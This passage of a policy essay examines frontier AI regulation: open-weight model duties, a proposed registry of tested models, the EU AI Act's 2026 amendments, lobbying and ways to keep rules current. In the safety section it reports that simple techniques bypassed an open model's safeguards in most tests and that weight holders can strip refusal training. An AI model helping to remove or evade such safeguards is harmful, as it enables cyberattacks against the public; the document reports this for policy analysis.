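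The limit's effect on the ranking would depend on how far below it today's companies are. If they all had room to improve, the followers could catch up once the leaders reached the limit, and competition would shift to price and quality. The bill would also pause advanced AI development, according to a November 2026 article in Reason. The company with the best model when the pause began would stay in the lead until it ended.

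Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman have proposed something between a wait and a ban. VandeHei and Allen describe it as a series of shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each one. Followers could catch up while the leaders were preparing their proof. But each follower would then need its own proof, at a largely fixed cost. A regulator could reduce that cost by publishing the methods that had already passed, as long as they didn't also teach competitors how to build the model.

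## What happens to developers who release open-weight models?

An order to withdraw a model works only if the company still controls the model. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could switch the model off because customers used it through Anthropic's own service. If Anthropic had published the model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone with a copy could have kept using it. Several duties in frontier AI rules depend on the developer keeping control of the model, so developers of open-weight models cannot meet them, however much they spend.

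### Duties that depend on controlling access

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, so it can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a weak safeguard and withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer loses these options permanently when it publishes the weights. It can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

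| Duty | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | Possible | Possible |
| Give outside evaluators access | The developer has to arrange it | Publishing the weights provides it |
| Protect the weights from theft | For as long as the model is in use | Until publication |
| Monitor use and ban users | Possible | Only on the developer's own service |
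| Repair a safeguard after release | Possible for every user | Old copies stay as they were |
| Withdraw the model | Possible | Impossible |

Publishing the weights makes two of these duties easier to meet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU's code lets developers give evaluators access by distributing the model publicly, and its security duties end once the weights are published.

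Publishing also limits what a developer can earn, because any cloud company can run the model and sell access to it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a report by Mozilla, a non-profit that promotes open models and is behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla looked at OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. Eight of the ten most used models there in August 2026 were open-weight, but closed providers had taken 96% of model revenue between May and September 2025. Open models may have gained revenue since then, but they earned little for their popularity.

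Some developers sell access before they publish. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI began selling its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. For those 12 days, Moonshot was the only company that could sell the model, and it could do everything that a closed developer can.

### Where the EU's exemption stops

EU law excuses developers of free and open-source models from the duty to document them for the AI Office and for companies that build on them. The Future Society put the combined cost of documentation and quality management at €360,000 per model, so the exemption probably saves less than that. The exemption does not cover copyright, so under the code, developers of open-source models still have to forbid infringing uses in the documentation.

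Companies that build on an open model may lack documentation for it. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none disclosed enough about the training data to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

The exemption ends when a model counts as a systemic risk, which EU law presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to document the model and take on the heavier duties. Under the code, it should also respond to an unacceptable risk with measures such as restricting use or withdrawing the model. Since it cannot do either once the weights are published, it can publish them only if it is confident that the risk will stay acceptable even if other people remove the safeguards. Small companies can ask the AI Office for help with monitoring, but that help cannot retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

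### A registry of tested models

Thomas proposes a self-regulator in which American developers would have a vote. It would not cover open-weight models, because their developers, many of them foreign, have no incentive to follow American safety rules. The duties would instead fall on the American businesses that deploy the models. The supervising agency would test models at public expense and keep a registry of those that passed, so that businesses would not each have to test the same model. Businesses could deploy only registered models, and would have to attest, under penalty, that they had not fine-tuned a model to weaken its safeguards or increase its dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, whoever submitted it could propose changes and pay for another test.

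The registry would cost the developer nothing, and the testing looks feasible, since CAISI has already assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help build cyberattacks and block fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards do.

The retesting fee could keep useful models off the list. Suppose a retest costs $150,000 and 50 start-ups want to use the model. Each has a reason to wait for another to pay. The agency could charge every later user a share of the bill, which would be $3,000 each if all 50 split it evenly.

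Delay would also matter. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, and CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. If American businesses had been forced to wait for the assessment, they would have lost two to seven weeks of access to a model that was already months behind the leading models.

A small business could find it hard to make the attestation honestly. A start-up that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions may weaken the model's safeguards by accident and lack the means to find out. The agency could publish a short automatic test for businesses to run after fine-tuning.

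Deciding what a model must do to pass is a harder problem. If it only has to refuse harmful requests, passing means little, because a user can remove the refusals. The agency would have to test what the model can do without its safeguards, and some useful models would fail.

Thomas accepts that a determined individual will get hold of an unregistered model, and expects the rules to work mainly on businesses, which account for most use. The size of the best open models makes the rules easier to enforce. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips, so most customers depend on a hosting company that could check the registry. Smaller models are harder to control. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites the group's 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less.

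### How open models restrain the leaders

A registry that kept out many open models would weaken one of the main limits on the leading companies' prices. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) relays figures from a congressional report. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (the unit of text for which developers charge) as Chinese ones. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens Americans requested through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

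The price of a finished task is a better comparison, and the gap between closed and open models varies widely. AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both always solved. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, about 2.5 times as much as GLM-5.2 at $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model, has a smaller price advantage. Willison found that it costs half as much as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Either OpenAI has priced its model to compete or Moonshot no longer needs to charge less than its rivals.

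Open models also give customers some independence. A business that runs its own copy can adapt it, and no supplier or government can switch it off. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its own model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, from the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, calls open-weight competition "one of the few checks" on the leading companies' power. In an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026), companies argued that an open ecosystem would encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology. Both firms have a commercial interest in open models, since Foundation Capital invests in start-ups that need cheap models and Microsoft rents out the computers that run them.

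In a July letter released by the House Homeland Security Committee, two Republican chairs investigating Chinese models acknowledged that companies may want "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers".

### How far behind are they?

Open models restrain the leading companies only while they stay close in ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the day a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it will grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

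Other researchers have used different tests. Epoch AI has its own index of general ability. Barry compares the same group's hacking skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) combines 17 benchmarks, some of which have secret questions.

| What the researchers compared | Source | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model, December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
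| General ability, best American open model, December 2026 | Raschka | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026, as of May | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Hacking, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| Benchmarks with public questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Benchmarks with secret questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |

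The gap is probably larger on secret questions because developers can train on public ones, intentionally or not. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that Moonshot's earlier model was about six months behind and thought its benchmark scores overstated its ability. Raschka's three-month figure is therefore probably near the low end. Even so, on all of these measures an open model matches a new closed one within a year.

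### The House chairs' report

On 20 November 2026 the two chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of their seven-month investigation. They found that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models because the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. They also found no American open-weight model that could compete on price and performance, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

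Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists several restrictions among the report's 12 recommendations. The government would ban Chinese models from its own systems and from work on federal contracts, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them.

Uren finds the chairs vague about the danger. They warn that ordinary security checks might miss problems, but that could be true of any AI system. DoorDash told the chairs that it treats the models' outputs as untrusted and accepts only secure file formats.

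The restrictions would still let private companies use Chinese models, but a company with a few government contracts might drop the models everywhere to avoid running two systems. Cursor has told the committees that it may phase out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, also develops the Grok models, so a leading developer could gain the business that Moonshot lost.

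A complete ban would face other obstacles. In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution warns that banning freely available models could conflict with constitutional protection of speech. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security says the administration may worry about harming start-ups. Both suggest procurement rules and published findings about security risks instead.

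The chairs' best idea for competition is a national open-weight initiative with public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to American frontier models, which small American developers could then use for training. Without such help, very large companies may supply most of the replacements for Chinese models. The best American open model is Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, and it trails the frontier by almost twice as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro does. China could also end the competition on its own, since Outlook India reports that Beijing is considering limits on overseas access to China's leading models.

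### The safety argument against exemptions

About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos and restricted access to it, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks without human help. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's tests but never worked against Claude models with safeguards. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (The Straits Times) reported that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos.

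Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers also found cause for concern. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. Epoch AI's researchers used it to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

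*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that when the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, it never managed the most severe kind of attack in 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20. That result is reassuring, but Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 only weeks later.

A developer's size was a poor guide to danger here. Z.ai spends far less on research computing each year than the spending threshold in Anthropic's proposed law. Distillation makes it even cheaper to approach the frontier. In July a White House official said that Moonshot may have run a covert platform to distil American models on a large scale. In thezvi's view, distillation from Claude clearly contributed to the success of Moonshot's Kimi K3 but was far from the only reason for it.

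The leading companies forbid rivals from distilling their models, and The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information to detect distillation. Stopping distillation would make small developers less dangerous, but it would also let the leading companies decide who may learn from their work.

Exempting open models also weakens the rules for closed ones. If the law makes closed developers guard a dangerous ability, and an open model offers the same ability without safeguards four to seven months later, the law has delayed access by only those months. That delay can still be useful. By Anthropic's account, the organisations with early access to Mythos used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in June in thinking that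 progress in open models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot.

### What a small but capable developer can afford

The most important checks on an open-weight model come before publication. The Future Society expected an outside evaluation of a 10^25 FLOP model to cost €138,000, about 0.07% of Z.ai's spending on research computing. Running the tests costs much less than designing them. One attempt at AISI's main simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten cost about $460. Experts had to build the simulated network first, but an institute that already has one can cheaply test other developers' models on it.

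Developers can also tolerate a delay between selling access to a model and publishing its weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted partners evaluated the model. A law could require a delay of perhaps 30 days for models with new dangerous abilities. The developer would keep earning during the delay, unlike a newcomer whose closed model is held up in a release review. It could also monitor how customers used the model while defenders repaired their systems.

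A waiting period does little good if the developer releases the weights regardless of what the tests find. GLM-5.3's safeguards were still easy to bypass after Z.ai's two-week wait. If a model can do serious harm without its safeguards, the regulator could require the developer to keep the weights private and sell access instead. This would hurt a company that attracts customers by giving its models away. The company would also have to pay for monitoring, as its closed rivals already do, but it would still have a product to sell.

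Regulators could limit these duties to models that would be more dangerous than any open model already available. Most start-ups that adapt existing models would then have no such duties, and perhaps one or two developers at a time would need a full evaluation. But one careless release would exempt all later models that are no more dangerous, even though criminals might benefit from having more models to choose from.

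A foreign developer can ignore these rules if it doesn't need customers in the country that makes them. Regulators there can still forbid hosting companies to offer an untested model. In the long run, Thomas favours Google's suggestion that each country test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. For open-weight models, that would require American and Chinese officials to trust each other's tests.

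## How can the rules change as fast as the technology?

About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, the open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks. Few rules change that quickly. The EU treated a set of amendments to its AI Act as urgent that year, but they still took eight months.

Rules that change slowly and rules that change quickly can both help the largest companies. A rule that goes out of date favours firms that have already adapted to it. If officials can easily rewrite the rule, companies have a reason to keep lobbying them, and those with the most lawyers and the best access can do so all year. Each revision also adds costs for legal advice, testing and staff time, which burden small firms most.

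Making rules hard to change does not always keep them stable. *Law Proofing the Future* describes ossification, in which agencies must follow so many procedures to write a rule that they avoid writing one. They use guidance documents and informal enforcement instead, which the public cannot easily see or challenge. The Commerce Department's private letter to Anthropic in June 2026 was an informal action of this kind. Companies with good access to officials cope best with such actions.

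The article's remedy is to write fewer rules for particular technologies and rely on general law, such as negligence, fraud and contract, which judges adapt case by case. A company cannot meet privately with a judge about the next version of a rule. But judges usually act only after someone has been harmed.

### Who can change what

The existing laws and proposals divide the power to change rules in very different ways:

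| Device | Who can change the rule | What they can change | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the EU's AI Act | Parliament and the Council, on the Commission's proposal | Anything | Eight months for the 2026 amendments |
| EU delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Drafting time, then three to six months for objections |
| EU code of practice | Experts chosen by the AI Office, with comments from others | How developers meet their duties | Just over nine months for the first version |
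| Yearly review under California's SB 53 | The legislature, on a state department's advice | Definitions, including thresholds | About a year after the advice |
| Safety frameworks under SB 53 | Each large frontier developer | Its own risk limits and methods | At once, if it publishes its reasons within 30 days |
| Thomas's proposed regulator | The industry body with its supervisor's approval, or the supervisor alone | Safety tests and standards | Depends on the supervisor's deadlines |

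The quickest of these methods lets companies change the rules themselves. A large developer in California can rewrite its own safety framework whenever it likes, as long as it explains the change. The slowest methods require a legislature to act. Under SB 53, a state department reviews the law but can only recommend changes, so a threshold it calls obsolete in January 2027 would probably stay in force until 2028.

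American agencies face a further delay. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that an agency that certified AI models would probably have to publish each new set of criteria and invite comments before adopting it. The law makes exceptions for emergencies and for military or foreign affairs, and according to the paper, AI rules could often qualify. Using these exceptions would save months, but small developers would lose the chance to submit written comments, one of their cheapest ways to influence a rule.

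The EU's delegated acts are a reasonable compromise between speed and control. For five years from August 2024, the law lets the Commission change the threshold. This power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time. Either can also block a change to the threshold by objecting within three months, a period that either can extend by another three.

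This procedure doesn't settle which way the threshold should move. Better training methods are a reason to lower it and cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, so a company can make a reasonable argument for whichever change suits it.

A trigger written into the law would limit officials' freedom over when to review the rules. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its top mark for adaptability to countries whose reviews start when the technology reaches a specified point. For example, a law might require a review whenever a model below the computation threshold outperforms one above it. By Epoch AI's estimates of computation, OpenAI's o3 would have triggered a review in 2025 by outscoring GPT-4.5. Officials would still decide what to do, but lobbyists could not persuade them to delay the review. The regulator would need reliable figures on computation, which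 only the developers have.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU's 2026 amendments to its AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, are the best test so far of how a large AI law adapts. They came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's rules on "high-risk" systems were due to start. Those rules cover AI used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products like medical devices.

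The technical standards on how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore moved the starting date for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The dates for general-purpose model developers' duties did not change, so the leading AI companies got no extra time for their frontier models.

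The AI Act already gave small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees, simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. The omnibus extends much of this relief to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees and limited revenue or assets. For a small mid-cap with €100 million in revenue, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules fell from €15 million to €3 million, or 3% of revenue. Smaller firms can also use a short documentation form, which outside assessors have to accept, and scale their quality management to their size.

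The relief should help growing firms, because a company that outgrows the EU's small-firm category will now lose its privileges later, when it is better able to pay. It will still face a sudden jump in costs, like the one that keeps some French firms at 49 employees, but later in its growth.

The mid-cap fine limit does not help small developers of general-purpose models, because a separate article of the AI Act sets their fines. Even for high-risk systems, the simpler route leaves many of the substantive requirements in place, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. In *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), the trade group ACT welcomes the changes for addressing several of its members' concerns but finds gaps.

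One clause helps established firms. A company that has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the rules start can keep selling that system without complying until it significantly changes the design. If two companies sell nearly identical hiring software, one from November 2027 and the other from January 2028, only the second has to comply straight away. The original act had a similar exemption, but the delay gives companies 16 more months to qualify for it. The exemption will end quickly for fast-changing products but could last for years for slow-changing ones.

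### Who asked for the delay?

Both very large and fairly small companies complained about the EU's AI Act. In July 2025, Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules* (2025) reported that European business leaders had written to ask for a two-year pause. SpaceDaily reports that they wanted it to cover general-purpose models as well, which the EU refused. More than 30 start-up founders and investors criticised the act in a separate letter, according to Verdict (2025). Poland had suggested a pause and the Czech Republic had asked for at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The Commission refused at first, then proposed a delay in November.

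The largest American companies wanted it too. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) sets the Commission's proposal beside lobbying papers from Meta, Google and several trade associations. It also reports that the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. But the final law differs from both the lobbying papers and the proposal:

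| Subject | What companies or their associations wanted | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | At least 12 months after standards appear | 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirms that enough support is ready, with a latest date | Fixed dates, the same as the proposal's latest ones |
| Registering systems that a developer judges not to be high-risk | No registration | No registration | Registration with less information |
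| Sensitive personal data for detecting bias | Allowed for all AI systems | Allowed where necessary | Allowed where strictly necessary, under six conditions |
| General-purpose model duties | A two-year pause | No pause | No pause |

The first row matters most for capture. Companies help write technical standards, so if the law could not start until the standards were ready, slow work on them would delay the law. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the Commission's proposal limited this delay by setting a latest start date. Members of Parliament went further and asked for fixed dates, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Fixed dates rule out an early start, but companies gain no extra time by dragging out the standards.

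Legislators also tightened the law after a scandal over xAI's Grok. They banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. The Commission had not proposed this ban. The AI Act requires a yearly review of its list of banned practices, but public outcry and a bill already in progress probably did more to bring about the ban than the review requirement did.

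### Adaptation or lobbying?

There is a fairly good case that the delay was healthy adaptation. Without standards, each company would have had to work out for itself what the rules required, and small firms are least able to do that. Start-ups and governments complained, as did the technology giants. Parliament's final vote was 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, and it followed negotiations in which industry lost several points.

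The process was weaker than the result. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) includes no impact assessment because the Commission considered the changes "technical in nature", but a 16-month delay to protections against unfair hiring and credit systems is more than technical. The Commission estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million but did not quantify the harm that the delayed rules might have prevented. It did consult widely, receiving 513 responses to its main call for evidence and 106 from a separate panel of small firms. It also held many private meetings, which are easier for companies with offices in Brussels.

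Under Carpenter and Moss's test, capture is possible but unproven. The delay matched what industry wanted, but the late standards alone justified some delay, and nobody has shown that lobbying made it longer. The final version helped nearly all companies that sell high-risk systems, and little in it specifically benefited the leading model developers. A second postponement after the standards are finished would be much stronger evidence of lobbying.

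One change in the omnibus weakens the EU's position against the largest developers by abolishing the Commission's power to make the code of practice valid for every developer. Nemitz and Oueslati had wanted the Commission to use that power as leverage. Legislators said codes have only limited legal effect, so formal approval was not strictly necessary. The Commission must still evaluate the code regularly, but the law sets no date for revising it. The largest data companies have more at stake in the GDPR amendments proposed in the same package, which are still under negotiation.

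### What other industries learned about scheduled reviews

Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen use "planned adaptation" to mean that a regulator commits in advance to gathering new evidence and revising its rules in response. They studied American health, safety and environmental rules in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010) and found few programmes that did both.

The US Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on major pollutants every five years, and this clause has both succeeded and failed. In 1997 the agency set its first limit on fine particles, an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Industry disputed the studies behind it, so Congress paid for more research, and an independent institute reanalysed the data and largely confirmed the original findings. The agency tightened the daily limit in 2006 and the annual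 one in 2012. Both reviews were late, but the agency did change the limits in response to the evidence.

The EPA set a limit on lead in the air in 1978 and didn't change it for 30 years. It looked at new evidence around 1990 but left the limit alone. It acted only after environmental campaigners sued and a federal court ordered it to finish a review, and in 2008 it cut the limit by 90%.

The law set the same five-year review deadline for two pollutants, particles and lead. New research on particles kept appearing and organisations were ready to sue, while there was no such pressure over lead for decades. A review date therefore works best if outsiders can take the regulator to court for missing it. California's yearly review of SB 53 is weaker, because the legislature doesn't have to act on the report even when it arrives on time.

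The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices submit a plan for updating their models after clearance, then make those updates without a new application. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) calls this the decisive instrument for devices that keep learning. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) criticizes the FDA's guidance for not specifying how to measure safety and effectiveness over time.

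A similar plan for frontier models would spare newcomers fresh uncertainty with every update. But few developers can predict what further training will do, so the plan would have to limit the results of an update, for example by requiring another evaluation if the model became markedly better at hacking.

### Expiry dates and trial schemes

An expiry date forces legislators to revisit a rule, because the rule lapses if they do nothing. It also helps the rule's opponents, since blocking a renewal is easier than winning a repeal. Companies have so far mostly asked for lighter AI rules, and an expiry date on safety duties would let them end those duties by stalling the renewal.

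Regular renewal can also give industry a recurring part in rewriting the rules. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, under a law that lapses every five years unless Congress renews it, as it always has. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its targets for review times with the companies that pay.

Expiry dates are more useful on exemptions. If a small-firm exemption or a postponement ends automatically, the companies that benefit have to persuade legislators to extend it. The omnibus's fixed starting dates work this way. Letting detailed testing methods expire would also be sensible, provided that a basic duty to test remained.

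Trial schemes can give regulators evidence for such decisions. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under an authority's supervision and does not face fines if it follows the agreed plan in good faith. Small firms get advice they could not easily buy, and officials learn about methods that the largest companies don't use. The omnibus gave EU countries until August 2027 to open their national sandboxes, a year later than the original deadline.

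It also lets the AI Office open an EU-wide sandbox with priority for smaller firms. This sandbox will cover systems from companies that also develop the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Few small firms fit either description. A start-up that builds on another company's model will normally have to use a national scheme.

### A supervisor that can write the rule

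Industry bodies can leave outdated rules in place. Under Thomas's plan, the government supervisor could write a rule itself if the industry-run regulator did not. Thomas draws on American securities law, which lets the SEC change FINRA's rules, and on energy law.

The electricity industry shows how quickly this kind of pressure can work. An industry body writes the reliability rules for the American grid, and a federal commission can order it to write a new one. In 2014, the year after gunmen damaged a Californian substation, the commission gave the body 90 days to propose a rule on physical security. The body met the deadline, and the commission approved the rule later that year. Thomas's supervisor would have a stronger threat because, unlike the commission, it could write the rule itself.

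The EU has a version of this too. If the Commission finds the code of practice inadequate, the AI Act lets it impose common rules instead. This partly makes up for the power that the omnibus abolished, because companies that weaken the code too far risk facing rules they did not help to write. The Commission has already judged the present code adequate, however, so it is unlikely to do so.

Fallback powers also shift lobbying to whoever holds them. A leading developer that wants to burden its rivals with a test could delay a decision in the industry body, then persuade the supervisor to impose the test. Thomas's requirements for public comment and written reasons make this tactic harder to hide.

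### Which parts should be easy to change?

The safest course is to make different parts of a rule change at different speeds. A basic duty, such as finding and reducing the risk of a catastrophe, does not depend on any technology, so it belongs in a statute that is hard to weaken. Testing methods go out of date fastest, so they belong in a code with a fixed revision date and public drafts, and a regulator should be able to write the replacement if the drafters fail to finish on time. Thresholds fall between the two and suit a delegated power like the EU's, with a published trigger that requires officials to consider a change.

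A CSIS comparison of American state bills with international rules also gives a reason to want more than one legislature writing rules. CSIS found that lighter state bills that mirrored existing company practice became law, while the strictest ones failed. So adaptation, left to itself, tends to follow what the leading companies already do. But after California and New York dropped mandatory outside evaluation from their bills, Illinois approved a law that includes it. A federal law that overrode the states would end such second attempts, unless it set only a minimum standard.

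None of these devices works without enough staff. The Commission estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time staff for its new tasks under the omnibus, and that only 15 of them could be found by moving existing employees. An understaffed regulator will fall behind on its reviews, leaving the old rules in force.
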